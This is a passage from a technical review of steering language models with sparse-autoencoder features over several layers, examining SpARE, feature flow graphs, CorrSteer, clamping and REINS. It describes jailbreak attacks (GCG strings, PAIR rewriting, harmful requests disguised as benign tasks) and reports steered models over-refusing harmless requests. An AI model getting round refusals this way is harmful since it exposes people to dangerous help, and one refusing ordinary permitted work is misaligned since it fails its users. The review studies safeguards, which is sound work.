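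Following the passage helps when the model's memory is out of date but hurts when the passage is false, so neither setting is always safe. The classifiers that detect a conflict do not show which source is right, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that another model might have to judge that. They also leave open whether the method works for complex reasoning or long texts.

A feature that seems to control a model's decision may only control the word the model uses to express it. Xin and colleagues found features that made the model answer "Unknown", which the prompt told it to say when the passage lacked the answer. When they changed the prompted word to "NULL", features from layer 19 or earlier still worked much better than later ones, whose success rate fell to about zero. Similarly, a developer who tests for only one stock refusal phrase could mistake a feature that produces that phrase for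 one that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Side effects matter more for a safeguard than for a question-answering experiment, because a safeguard must also run on ordinary requests. Zhao and colleagues found that when the model already followed the desired source, SpARE preserved that behaviour about as well as worked examples did. Zhang and colleagues got less favourable results on questions where passage and memory agreed. The models answered at least 99% of these correctly without steering, but between 77% and 95% with SpARE, depending on the model and question set. Zhang and colleagues' own smaller edit kept accuracy at 95% or above. SpARE also lowered Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 62.6% to between 53% and 55%.

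SpARE's control did not always carry over to new material. On FaithEval, whose passages are written around a false answer from the start, Llama 3.1 8B followed the passage in 48.0% of cases without steering. SpARE was supposed to raise this figure but lowered it to 13.1% or less. In Gemma, the figure changed little or rose.

Editing only the last token of the prompt suits a short factual answer, but harmful content can begin anywhere in a long answer, so a safety edit would probably have to act on many tokens. When Zhang and colleagues applied SpARE to every token, Gemma produced fragments of web addresses, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69.6% to 23.0%, about what guessing would give. With their own edit, the score was 60.1% or 67.1%, depending on which question set supplied the features.

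## Suppressing and adding topics with feature flow graphs

Laptev and colleagues steered open-ended text by starting from a feature for some topic, finding similar features at other layers, and editing the whole chain. They linked the features by comparing SAE weights, which required no recorded examples. SpARE, by contrast, picks its features from recorded examples of the behaviour to be controlled and edits the point at which a short answer begins. Laptev and colleagues released their work as a preprint in February 2025 and published it at the ICML machine learning conference that July.

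### From matching directions to a flow graph

Take a feature with decoder direction $f$. Its match at another location is the feature $j$ whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with $f$:

$$j=\arg\max_k\; f\cdot d_k .$$

The directions have length one, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Several features can share the same match, unlike in one-to-one pairing. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers translated layer 14 features into layer 15 features and rebuilt the residual stream from them. The simple rule explained 79.1% of the variance, slightly more than the best one-to-one pairing, which explained 78.6%.

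To find out where a feature at the end of a layer came from, they look for its match in three places that feed into it: the previous layer's residual stream (R), the output of the MLP (M) and the output of attention (A). The highest cosine found in each place is its score:

$$s(P)=\max_k\; f\cdot d^{(P)}_k,\qquad P\in\{R,M,A\}.$$

The researchers interpret the scores in four ways:

| $s(R)$ | $s(M)$ and $s(A)$ | Interpretation |
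|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | The feature already existed and the layer passed it on |
| High | At least one high | The feature existed, and the MLP or attention modified it |
| Low | At least one high | The MLP or attention may have created it |
| Low | Both low | Similarity alone cannot explain it |

What counts as a high score differs from layer to layer. The best match among 16,000 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08, so even a score of 0.3 is well above chance.

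The comparison works only between vectors of the same length. The public Gemma Scope SAEs for attention use vectors of 2,048 entries, so the researchers trained their own attention SAEs for every layer. They suspected that they had trained these poorly, because attention predecessors were rare in Gemma but common in Llama 3.1 8B, where they used public SAEs.

Repeating the match from layer to layer produces a flow graph. Laptev and colleagues give the example of 24/res/14548, a particle physics feature. These are some of the residual stream features on its path, with their labels shortened:

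| Layer | What the label describes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Neglect or care in family relationships |
| 1 | Metaphorical language and scientific terms |
| 6 | Dark matter detection |
| 7 | Particle physics measurements |
| 11 | W and Z bosons |
| 17 | Gauge bosons and their interactions |
| 24 | Particle physics and the Standard Model |

The path moves from experiments and measurements towards theory, and the scores suggest where the MLP contributed. At layer 17, the feature has a cosine similarity of 0.79 with an MLP feature for gauge theories and 0.48 with its predecessor in the residual stream. The researchers conclude that the MLP added the gauge theory content to an existing feature. They say the same of the layer 7 feature, although its scores are 0.82 for the MLP and only 0.3 for the residual stream. It looks more like a new feature according to their table for interpreting the scores, so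 the classification involves some judgement.

The layer 0 feature shows how a chain of good matches can end at a different concept. Each link compares only neighbouring layers, and small changes in direction can add up. Two directions with a cosine of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, so after two such links a chain could be 120 degrees from where it began, with a cosine of −0.5. For steering, the researchers read the labels along each graph and kept the features that still seemed relevant.

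### Removing a predecessor

A match between directions does not show that one feature causes another. As a first check, the researchers took 5,000 tokens from web text, children's stories, Python code and mathematical writing, and recorded which of each active feature's three matches were also active. The most common result was that none were. Which matches were active also depended on context. Of the features whose only active match at some token was in the previous residual stream, 72% had no active match at some other token. A flow graph therefore lists possible routes to a feature, and the model may use a different one in each sentence.

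The causal test went further. At layers 6, 12 and 18, the researchers collected 13,106 cases of an active feature in web text. They subtracted the matched predecessor's contribution at that token, ran the rest of the model again and checked whether the descendant had switched off. They also measured the relative fall in its activation,

$$1-\frac{z_{\text{new}}}{z_{\text{old}}},$$

which is 1 if the feature switches off completely and 0 if nothing changes. A feature that falls from 8 to 2, for instance, scores 0.75.

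Success rates in their plot range from roughly 30% to 70%, depending on the matching rule and on which predecessors they removed. Predecessors in the residual stream had the most influence. Removing one of several active predecessors affected a feature less than removing a sole predecessor did, and in most cases the feature switched off only after they had removed all of them. Often it stayed active even then, with no predecessor that the method could identify.

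The closest match was a much better target than a random choice from the five closest, so a feature's rank is informative about its causal role. But this control is narrow, because all five candidates resemble the descendant and the researchers did not remove unrelated features of similar strength for comparison.

For the residual stream, part of the effect also follows from simple addition, since each layer adds its output to the stream. Suppose a predecessor has an activation of 10 and its direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the descendant's. Subtracting the predecessor removes 9 units along the descendant's direction, so the descendant must weaken unless the layer puts those units back. The test confirms that the layer usually does not restore them in full. This is useful for steering, but it is weaker evidence of how the model computes the feature.

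One result casts some doubt on the measurements. After the researchers removed an MLP predecessor, a few features appeared to gain a predecessor in the attention output of the same layer. Attention runs before the MLP, so the edit should not have affected it. The researchers attributed this to sporadic behaviour in the model.

### Suppressing physics

In the main steering experiment, the researchers tried to stop Gemma 2 2B from writing about "scientific concepts and entities", such as black holes and quantum mechanics. They chose starting features by their Neuronpedia labels, including 23/res/4086 (forces in physical systems) and 24/res/7017 (electromagnetic interactions), and built flow graphs from them. Every text continued the prompt "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is" for at most 96 tokens.

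GPT-4o mini rated each text from 0 to 5 for coherence and for the presence of the topic. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the combined score is

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{topic})\times\text{coherence}.$$

A text with a topic rating of 0.2 and a coherence of 0.6 scores 0.48, the same as a text with a topic rating of 0.4 and a coherence of 0.8, although the first is less about physics and less coherent.

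The researchers multiplied the contribution of each selected feature by a factor $r$, which ranged from 0, which removes the feature, to −64, which subtracts 65 times its contribution. They compared editing the features at a single layer $l$ with editing them at every layer from 0 to $l$, which they call cumulative steering.

Cumulative steering scored higher than the single-layer version, and both scored higher than editing only the starting features, though the best scores plotted all lie between about 0.50 and 0.70. The single-layer version did better with more extreme factors, and its best layer was then closer to the start of the model. With milder factors, the effect of the edit was spread over many layers. Laptev and colleagues take this as a sign that several small changes may work better than one large one.

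These results reflect two advantages. The graph supplied features that the researchers had not found by searching labels, and cumulative steering edited more layers. The single-layer version had only the first advantage and still beat the starting set, so only the difference between single-layer and cumulative steering can be evidence for using several layers. Comparing the starting set with the full graph does not isolate the effect of the number of layers, because the starting set was also spread over several layers, including 22, 23 and 24.

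The researchers did not match the total size of the edits. At the same factor, cumulative steering up to layer 20 can edit 21 layers, while single-layer steering edits one. The range of factors still allows a rough comparison. An edit at one layer with $r=-64$ subtracts 65 times a feature's contribution. Edits at 20 layers with $r=-2$ subtract three times the contribution at each, or 60 times in all if the features contribute equally and point the same way. The true total would be lower, because an early edit can switch off later features, leaving nothing for the later edits to subtract. If cumulative steering at $r=-2$ beat the best single-layer result at $r=-64$, larger total edits would be an unlikely explanation. That comparison requires the size of the changes actually made, which the researchers did not report.

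They also did not report how many texts they generated per setting. They sampled at a temperature of 1.27, which makes word choice more random than the model's own probabilities would, so scores could vary considerably between small batches. Picking the best of 26 layers adds to the problem, since a method with noisier scores is more likely to produce one very high value.

Any coherent text without physics gets a high combined score, even if it ignores the question. The combined score also leaves out the judge's ratings for two neighbouring subjects, scientific personalities and research methods, which could have helped measure how much related material the edit removed. A developer who wanted to block one dangerous subject would need to know whether the model could still discuss related ones.

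### Adding four topics

To add topics, the researchers took four layer 12 features that Chalnev, Siu and Conmy had used: anger and frustration, mental health issues, weddings and marriage, and religion and God. The prompt was "I think", and the model wrote up to 36 more tokens. This time they added decoder directions at every token.

They followed each graph in both directions from layer 12 and cut it where the cosine with the previous residual stream fell below 0.5. They kept MLP and attention features with a cosine of at least 0.15, a low threshold that is less than twice the highest cosine expected from 16,000 random directions.

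Adding many features at full strength could easily overwhelm the model, so the researchers tried three rules for spreading the strength over the layers. The constant rule uses the same strength $s$ everywhere. The exponential rule uses

$$s'=s\,e^{\alpha l},\qquad \alpha=-0.05,$$

at layer $l$. The linear rule starts at $s$ on the first layer of the graph and falls in equal steps to 1 on the last. They settled on these values after reading a small batch of test completions. They also used folding to allow for the larger vectors at later layers.

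With a starting strength of 8, one feature per layer and a graph that runs from layer 9 to layer 15, the rules would give these strengths before folding:

| Rule | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 15 | Sum over seven layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 8 | 8 | 8 | 56 |
| Exponential | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 30.9 |
| Linear | 8 | 4.5 | 1 | 31.5 |

If all seven directions are the same, the sum equals the total dose, and even the two declining rules would push the model almost four times as far as a single edit of strength 8.

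Cumulative steering usually made the topic stronger but could make the text worse. Simply steering more strongly would produce the same pattern. However, the researchers tried a range of strengths and reported the best result for each method, so the single-layer version might be able to match cumulative steering by using a larger $s$. A clearer test would compare the strength of the topic under each method at the same level of coherence.

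The judge's instructions may also have favoured the graphs. Under them, the judge had to give a high topic rating to any text with an explainable connection to the subject. For example, Italian should count towards the history of Rome. A graph adds features related to the starting one, so it is likely to produce such loosely connected text. But an editor who wants a text about weddings might care about the difference between a wedding and an official ceremony.

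For some topics, a layer other than 12 gave the best result. In a smaller experiment on the topic of research methodology, the researchers started from ten features at layers 12 to 25 and followed their graphs back. They got their best result at layer 5, earlier than any of the starting features, though they cautioned that they had not tuned the settings properly. For cumulative steering they used a starting strength of 3 and $\alpha=-0.25$, so the strength had fallen to about 0.15 by layer 12, and nearly all the steering took place before the layers where they had first found the topic.

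This suggests that flow graphs could also help find a good layer for a single edit. Other research suggests that a wider search would improve steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly respond to a concept in the model's input from features that influence its output. Features with high scores for influencing output steered much better, while those that mainly responded to the concept were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant. The experiments used Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope residual stream SAEs, the same family that Laptev and colleagues steered.

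Choosing features by their Neuronpedia labels can easily yield ones that respond to a topic but don't make the model write about it. A flow graph adds more candidates, some of which may influence the output more. It could therefore have a smaller advantage over a single feature chosen for its effect on output. The problem is probably less serious for suppression, which needs features that are active when the topic comes up. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* covers only steering with one feature at a time and doesn't address how several features interact.

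The steering results also come from a single model with 2 billion parameters. Laptev and colleagues repeated their analysis of feature origins on Llama 3.1 8B and found a broadly similar pattern across layers, but they did not steer that model.

### London and fashion

Flow graphs may also help explain unwanted effects, such as the fashion texts that Chalnev, Siu and Conmy got when they steered strongly with the London feature, 12/res/14455. When Laptev and colleagues traced the feature backwards, most of its matches in the first half of the model had labels about fashion. At layers 17 and 18, the graph included features for conferences, which the researchers connected with shows and exhibitions. They suggested that the whole graph might represent fashion and design exhibitions in London.

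An edit at layer 12 cannot activate a fashion feature at layer 5, because the model has already computed that layer. The fashion theme must therefore come from the direction that the edit adds. If the London direction partly overlaps with a direction for fashion, adding London also adds some fashion. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.3, a strength of 10 adds 3 units of fashion and a strength of 100 adds 30. The smaller amount might have no visible effect while the larger one dominates the text, which would fit the appearance of the fashion theme at high strength.

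This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the side effect and did not test it. They could have subtracted the part of the London direction that overlaps with fashion and steered again. If the fashion shows had disappeared and London had remained, that would have supported the explanation from the graph. Another possible explanation is that the feature responds to both London and fashion, and its label is too narrow.

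Graphs can also be interpreted in many ways. The London graph contains a feature for iron, which the researchers' account doesn't mention. In the wedding graph, the early features concern official openings, inaugurations and statements by officials. The researchers explain that a wedding is itself an official procedure. That may be right, but a reader can find a connection between most pairs of subjects, especially when the labels are vague. Before relying on a graph to warn of side effects, a developer would want evidence that it can predict side effects nobody has yet observed, along with a count of its false alarms.

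### Who was first

Laptev and colleagues wrote in their preprint that, to the best of their knowledge, they were "the first to use SAE features from different layers to control LLM generation". Taken literally, that is incorrect, because SpARE also edits SAE features at several layers and appeared in October 2024, almost four months before they submitted their preprint on 5 February 2025. The preprint does not cite SpARE.

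A narrower claim to be first still holds because, unlike SpARE, Laptev and colleagues chose features for their links across layers and included features from MLP and attention outputs. They also steered the subject of free text rather than a choice between two known answers. Their introduction is closer to this narrower claim where it describes the flow graph framework as the first demonstration of "such" steering.

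Matching features requires only the SAE weights, but the complete procedure also relies indirectly on data, because the labels come from text that activates each feature. It also relies on people to read those labels and decide which features to keep. This choice is easy for a topic such as weddings. It is harder for subtle manipulation, where someone would first have to find features with that label and then judge whether the label still fits their predecessors.

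### The claim about harmful or biased output

None of these experiments tested the impact statement's prediction about harmful or biased output. Laptev and colleagues were more modest in their lay summary for the conference, where they promised "more precise control" and did not mention harm or bias.

The evaluation could not have detected a change in harm, because in both steering experiments the researchers told GPT-4o mini not to judge the texts on ethical grounds. This made sense for measuring a topic, but it means that an abusive text and a helpful one about mental health could receive the same rating. Anger and mental health were the topics closest to a safety use, and the researchers steered towards them but never away from them.

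The suppression result offers some support for the prediction. Physics was a demanding test in one respect, because the prompt asked for it directly. If a model's harmful output depends on a subject it rarely needs, suppressing that subject could reduce the harm. But most dangerous subjects also have legitimate uses. Suppressing features for explosives might prevent the model from giving instructions for a bomb, but also from giving advice on what to do after finding an old grenade. Features selected by subject may not distinguish harmful text from legitimate text, because the harm depends on what the text helps a reader do.

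Bias is even harder to treat as a topic. A model may rank one of two equally qualified job applicants lower because of a name without mentioning the group the name suggests. A judge looking for a subject in the text would find nothing to score, and an editor searching feature labels for that subject might suppress the wrong features.

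## Refusing harmful requests with one feature per layer: CorrSteer

Harmful text can be about many subjects, but a refusal is fairly easy to recognise, so researchers can look for the features that accompany it. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) recorded which features were active when a model succeeded at a task, then added those features at up to 31 layers in the same pass. One of the tasks was refusing harmful requests, so their experiments come much closer than those of Laptev and colleagues to testing whether multi-layer steering can make a model safer.

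### Selecting features by outcome

The method starts with a set of prompts and a score for each of the model's answers. For refusal, the score $y$ is 1 if a small classifier judges that the model refused and 0 if it did not. While the model writes, the researchers record the SAE features at every layer except the first, and keep each feature's highest activation over the generated tokens, $z_i$. They then calculate how closely the two go together:

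$$r_i=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z_i,y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_i)\operatorname{Var}(y)}}.$$

This correlation is close to 1 for a feature that is strong in refusals and weak elsewhere, and close to 0 for an unrelated feature. The steering strength is the feature's average activation over the successful answers. For example, a feature that peaks at 6 and 4 in two refusals, and at 0 and 1 in two answers that comply, has a correlation with refusal of about 0.94 and a steering strength of 5.

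Cho and colleagues compared three ways of using the ranking:

- CorrSteer-S adds the single feature with the highest correlation at any layer.
- CorrSteer-A adds the top feature from each layer.
- CorrSteer-P starts from the same list as A, but keeps only features that improve the score on a few validation prompts when added alone.

Like SpARE, CorrSteer does not need to match features across dictionaries. The edit begins at the last token of the prompt and continues through the whole answer. At run time it uses only the finished vectors, not the SAEs. With 4,000 examples, the procedure took about nine minutes on one graphics card, including evaluation.

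Unlike SpARE, CorrSteer adds the same vectors every time, whether the user has asked for a recipe or a bomb.

### Refusal rates on HarmBench

HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests. Cho and colleagues used 108 of them to select features, about 12 for validation and 280 for testing. The table gives the percentage of test requests refused. The figures for Gemma 2 2B are averages over five random splits of the data, with standard deviations.

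| Version | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46.6 ± 2.8 | 0.7 |
| S (one feature) | 46.6 ± 0.8 | 0.4 |
| P (pruned set) | 66.1 ± 20.2 | 15.7 |
| A (one feature per layer) | 73.8 ± 8.8 | 17.9 |

Steering Gemma with one feature per layer raised its refusal rate by 27 percentage points, while steering with a single feature made no difference. The gain varied considerably with the data split, especially for the P variant. Cho and colleagues attribute this variation to the small sample and recommend about 4,000 examples for stable results.

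Pruning on about 12 validation prompts is particularly unreliable. In Llama, 27 of the 31 features passed, so by the rule for P, each must have produced at least one extra refusal on its own. Yet the single feature in S produced no gain on 280 test prompts.

The Llama model had no safety training and refused only two of the 280 test requests without steering. At that rate, it would refuse about one of the 108 selection prompts, so the correlations would mostly reflect which features happened to be strong in that one answer. Surprisingly, A still raised refusals to 50. Some of these may be weak refusals. When asked how to steal enriched uranium, the steered model replied that it didn't know because it was not a nuclear physicist. Cho and colleagues count this as a genuine refusal, but it reads more like a statement of ignorance.

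Only some of the features selected in Gemma have an obvious link to refusal. The last layer's feature is labelled "negative sentiments or refusals", and the feature with the highest correlation, at layer 7, concerns the rejection of arguments in court cases. Others are labelled as relating to semicolons, worship and food. A feature can correlate with refusal just because refusals are short, formal or written in the first person.

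### More layers or a larger dose

Cho and colleagues conclude from the difference between A and S that combining layers achieves more than a single feature can. But A also makes a far larger change. In one run on Gemma for which they list the strength of every selected feature, the top-correlated feature, which S would use, has a strength of about 5, while the 25 strengths in A add up to about 495.

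If the decoder directions all have length one, the total dose of A is therefore about 100 times that of S when they point the same way, and about 131, or 26 times that of S, when they are all at right angles to each other. These ratios overstate the difference in effect, because about three-fifths of the summed strength is in the last seven layers, where Gemma's residual stream vectors are longer. Even so, a change of 5 at layer 7 may have been too small to matter.

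S's strength comes from the feature's average activation, and Cho and colleagues did not report trying larger values for it on HarmBench. They also did not test a single late feature at its much higher natural strength, such as the layer 23 feature, whose strength is about 62. Either test would have helped separate the effect of the number of layers from the effect of the edit's size. The comparison shows only that a large edit spread over 25 layers works better than a very small one at a single layer.

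### Controls

To check that the selection mattered, the researchers replaced the chosen features with the same number of random ones at each layer and tested Gemma on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. Features selected for MMLU had raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 55.5%. Random features reduced it to 6.3%, mainly because the model stopped answering in the required format. When the researchers allowed only the letters A to D, accuracy was 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

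The control shows that adding random features at many layers can ruin a model. It is weaker evidence that correlation finds the best features, because almost any reasonable method would beat a random choice that does so much damage. A random control on HarmBench would have been more relevant to refusal.

Two other variations used harmful requests, on a split where A reached 67.5%. In one, the researchers averaged activations over the generated tokens instead of taking the highest, and the refusal rate fell to zero. The same variation scored 53.65% on XSTest, the set of unsafe requests and alarming but harmless ones. That is exactly the share of safe prompts in their version of XSTest, so a model that never refuses would get the same score. A model that produces gibberish could also get it, because the classifier detects only refusals.

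The other variation subtracted the features most associated with failure, which for HarmBench means complying with the request. This raised refusals only from 44.6% to 47.9%, and it sharply reduced accuracy on some other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accuracy fell from 14.0% to 0.7%. In both cases the amount subtracted was fixed, so removing a feature only where it is active might still work.

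### Side effects and fine-tuning

Cho and colleagues measure unwanted changes with a side-effect ratio:

$$\text{SER}=\frac{\text{answers that became wrong}}{\text{all answers that changed between right and wrong}}.$$

On MMLU, A corrected an average of 697 answers and spoiled 182, a ratio of 182/879, or 0.21. Fine-tuning the model on the same examples gave nearly the same accuracy (55.8%, against 55.5% for A), but it corrected 1,616 answers and spoiled 1,108, a ratio of 0.41.

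CorrSteer does not report fine-tuning results for HarmBench, so the comparison does not show that steering teaches refusal better than fine-tuning. It also does not favour A on every task, since A had a ratio of 0.74 on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 0.65 for fine-tuning.

CorrSteer failed most clearly on GSM8K. Even with features selected for correct answers to these problems, A lowered accuracy from 54.4% to 40.3%, with a standard deviation of 24.4 across three runs. S and P lowered it by about one percentage point. Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy, to 47.0%. The researchers suggest that each step of a calculation needs different steering, whereas CorrSteer adds the same vectors throughout.

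The ratio has a more basic limitation on HarmBench, where every request is harmful, so an answer can only "become wrong" if the model complies with a request it previously refused. A model that began refusing everything would have a perfect ratio of zero. The reported counts also fit poorly with the refusal rates. In Llama, A reportedly turned six refusals into compliance, although the unsteered model refused only two test requests.

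### Over-refusal

Cho and colleagues write that the gain on HarmBench comes with little harm to ordinary use, because "XSTest over-refusal remains low". Their own test of different strengths contradicts this. On one of the five splits, they multiplied all the strengths in A by the same factor and measured three things at once:

| Strength | Harmful requests refused (HarmBench) | Safe requests refused (XSTest) | MMLU accuracy |
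|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| Half | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| Normal | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 times | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| Double | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

The unsteered model refused 2.4% of safe requests, and the model steered at normal strength refused about nine times as many. The researchers call normal strength the best compromise. It is clearly better than 1.5 times normal strength, which causes more over-refusal without any gain. The choice between half and normal strength is less obvious, because normal strength adds 6 percentage points of refusals on harmful requests but 12 on safe ones.

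At double strength, the model refuses far fewer harmful requests than it did before steering, so a developer should not expect more strength to make it safer. The low over-refusal in the double-strength row is not an improvement, because the model no longer works properly.

The overall XSTest score for A is 87.0%, slightly above the unsteered 86.4%. It does not show the problem because it combines safe and unsafe requests, so additional refusals of unsafe requests can offset mistaken refusals of safe ones. The score may also come from a different edit, because the appendix lists separate features for XSTest.

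The selection method helps explain why over-refusal rises. All the HarmBench prompts are harmful, so "success" just means refusing. A feature for refusing everything would correlate with success just as well as one for recognising danger, and there are no harmless prompts to distinguish the two.

In practice, harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones. Take 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and apply the rates from the table:

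| | No steering | Normal strength | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, out of 100 | 46 | 60 | about 14 more |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 9,900 | 235 | 2,167 | about 1,930 more |

Without steering, about one refusal in six would concern a harmful request. With steering, it would be about one in 37.

Steering would block a smaller share of ordinary harmless requests, because the safe prompts in XSTest are chosen to look dangerous. One asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. If over-refusal on everyday requests rose by a tenth as much as on XSTest, steering would block about 190 more harmless requests to stop the 14 harmful ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage those 14 could do.

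The single-feature experiments of He and colleagues suggest that steering may make models refuse more everyday requests. On ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, steering raised the refusal rate from 0.8% to 28.5% in Qwen3-4B and from 0.9% to 10.6% in Qwen3-1.7B. After steering, the smaller model refused slightly fewer of the safe XSTest prompts (9.6%). These rates may be too high, since He and colleagues detected refusals by stock phrases. They also used a different method from CorrSteer. Still, a developer would have to measure over-refusal on real traffic before assuming that it is low.

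### Refusal from a single layer

Steering at a single layer can be enough to change how often a model refuses. The main evidence comes from O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024). In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, they steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, at layer 6. They asked it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and found 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then increased each feature's activation in turn on 250 test prompts to see which produced more refusals.

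Their edit is called clamping. It sets a feature's activation to a fixed value $c$ whatever its current activation $a$, which changes the residual stream to

$$h'=h+(c-a)\,d.$$

With $c=12$, clamping adds 12 to an inactive feature but only 2 to one already at 10. Unlike adding a fixed amount, clamping therefore cannot push a feature above the chosen level.

The table shows results for the two most promising features, separately and together. The refusal rates are for WildGuard, a set that includes harmful requests disguised as role-play or hypothetical scenarios.

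| Edit at layer 6 | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 57.5% | 76.9% |
| Both features at 12 | 98.8% | 90.3% | 26.0% | 8.3% |

Another method, which steers one feature at one layer, raised refusals of unsafe requests by up to 38 percentage points. Its models and test sets differ from CorrSteer's, so this does not show that it is the better method. But given this result, S's failure is poor evidence against single-layer steering.

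Adding a second feature at full strength, much like steering more strongly with one, slightly increased refusals of unsafe requests but did far more damage elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues used feature 22373 for their main tests because it raised refusals of unsafe requests most. Feature 20528 raised them less but struck a better balance between refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones. As with CorrSteer, choosing features for refusal alone favours those that make the model refuse too much.

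Refusals did not cause the fall in MMLU and GSM8K scores, since the researchers found none in the answers. On MMLU, the steered model picked option C much more often than any other. To test whether steering refusal did unusual harm, the researchers also raised a feature for Western philosophy. This could lower scores even more, and once led the model to credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from this kind of steering in general.

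CorrSteer barely changed MMLU accuracy at normal strength, but the edit affected only one position per question. It starts at the last token of the prompt, and Cho and colleagues had the model answer each question with a single token. A long answer gives the edit many more chances to do damage, so this result doesn't show that spreading the edit over many layers protects accuracy.

O'Brien and colleagues got better results against GCG attacks with smaller edits. In these attacks, a program searches for a string of characters that makes a model begin its answer by agreeing to the request. Such strings succeeded 53.8% of the time against the unsteered model. Clamping both features to 4 reduced the success rate to 13.0%, while the MMLU score fell by only three points and the GSM8K score rose slightly, and clamping them to 6 reduced the success rate to 3.3%.

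But the researchers had optimised the strings against the unsteered model, so an attacker who knew about the steering might do better. Low strengths also gave little protection against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. Clamping feature 22373 to 6 reduced PAIR's success rate only from 91.4% to 82.0%. Clamping it to 12 reduced the rate to 10.0%, but the model also lost much of its general ability.

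The same trade-off appeared in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Refusals of unsafe WildGuard requests rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, refusals of safe ones rose from 3.1% to 11.9%, and MMLU fell by nine points. The researchers chose layer 6 in both models because its SAE had the lowest training error of those they trained, so another layer might have worked better for refusal.

He and colleagues steered at layers 18 and 19 of their two Qwen3 models. As steering strength increased, the models' refusal rates for unsafe requests rose, peaked, and then fell almost to zero. Much the same happened in CorrSteer, so spreading the edit over many layers evidently does not prevent the collapse. The gains were also smaller on WildGuard than on XSTest, so testing with direct requests can make a refusal feature look more reliable than it is. In Qwen3-4B, refusals of unsafe WildGuard requests rose only from 40.5% to 54.9%.

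### Disguised requests

In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested CorrSteer-A on Qwen3.5-4B-Base with harmful requests hidden in plausible tasks. One prompt presents money laundering as help with a film's crowdfunding campaign. They sorted the outputs into harmful answers, clear refusals, other safe answers, and collapsed text such as empty or repetitive output.

| Test set | Harmful without steering | Harmful with CorrSteer-A | Refused with CorrSteer-A | Collapsed with CorrSteer-A |
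|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests | 90.3% | 43.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| HarmBench | 57.0% | 15.0% | 66.4% | 2.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 53.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 0% |
| AdvBench | 49.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The HarmBench result supports Cho and colleagues' main finding on a newer model, and most of the reduction in harmful answers there came from real refusals. On AdvBench, another set of direct harmful requests, the model gave no harmful answers, but only because none of its answers were usable. Counting only harmful answers would have made the model look perfectly safe.

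Ding and colleagues attribute the uneven results to CorrSteer's need for successful examples. The unsteered model refused only 3.7% of the disguised requests, so CorrSteer had few refusals to learn from. They had also deliberately made the set hard by revising the disguised prompts until this same model answered most of them.

CorrSteer-A reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score only from 50.0% to 46.3%, but its score on MT-Bench, which grades longer answers in a conversation, fell from 7.25 to 3.65 out of 10. This fits the concern that tests with one-token answers miss much of the damage.

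Their own method, REINS, tries to weaken the harmful answer as well as strengthen refusal. It has the model begin an answer that isn't shown, then finds the 12 features from layer 14 onwards that most support that beginning. It sets those features to zero throughout the final answer and adds two refusal features during the first eight tokens. On the disguised requests, harmful answers fell to 26.3% and refusals rose to 63.7%, with little collapsed text. Suppression on its own mostly produced safe answers that weren't refusals, while adding only the refusal features still left many harmful answers. The researchers did not compare the full method with a version confined to one layer.

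When REINS steers on every prompt, it has the same weakness as CorrSteer. The refusal rate on harmless versions of the disguised requests rose from 3.7% to 22.3%, and the MT-Bench score fell to 3.15. The researchers therefore added a gate, which compares the prompt's SAE features with a pattern typical of harmful prompts and turns steering on only if they are similar enough. With the gate, the model refused only 4.7% of the harmless versions, and the MT-Bench score returned to 7.22.

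In the example of 10,000 requests, these rates would mean refusing about 59 more harmful requests and about 100 more harmless ones, a far better trade-off than the one calculated for CorrSteer. The comparison is rough because the prompts and models differ, and because the researchers set the gate's threshold using the same kinds of prompts as in the test.

The gate opened for 99.3% of the harmful test prompts and 4.3% of their harmless versions, so a developer could skip steering and return a fixed refusal whenever the gate opened. On these prompts, that would block nearly all the harmful requests, whereas the gated version of REINS still gave harmful answers to 26.7% of them.

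## Reducing toxicity and sycophancy with aligned features: CircuitSteer

CorrSteer picks the best feature at each layer without checking whether the chosen features are related. In *CircuitSteer*, released in August 2026, Saadatinia and colleagues use only features that appear to be linked across layers. They tried to reduce toxic language, angry text and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and succeeded in most of their tests. Because toxic language is a kind of harmful output, their experiments bear directly on the prediction in Laptev and colleagues' impact statement. They attribute the method's success to combining several layers and features with compatible directions, but only some of their results fit that explanation.

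### Linking features across layers

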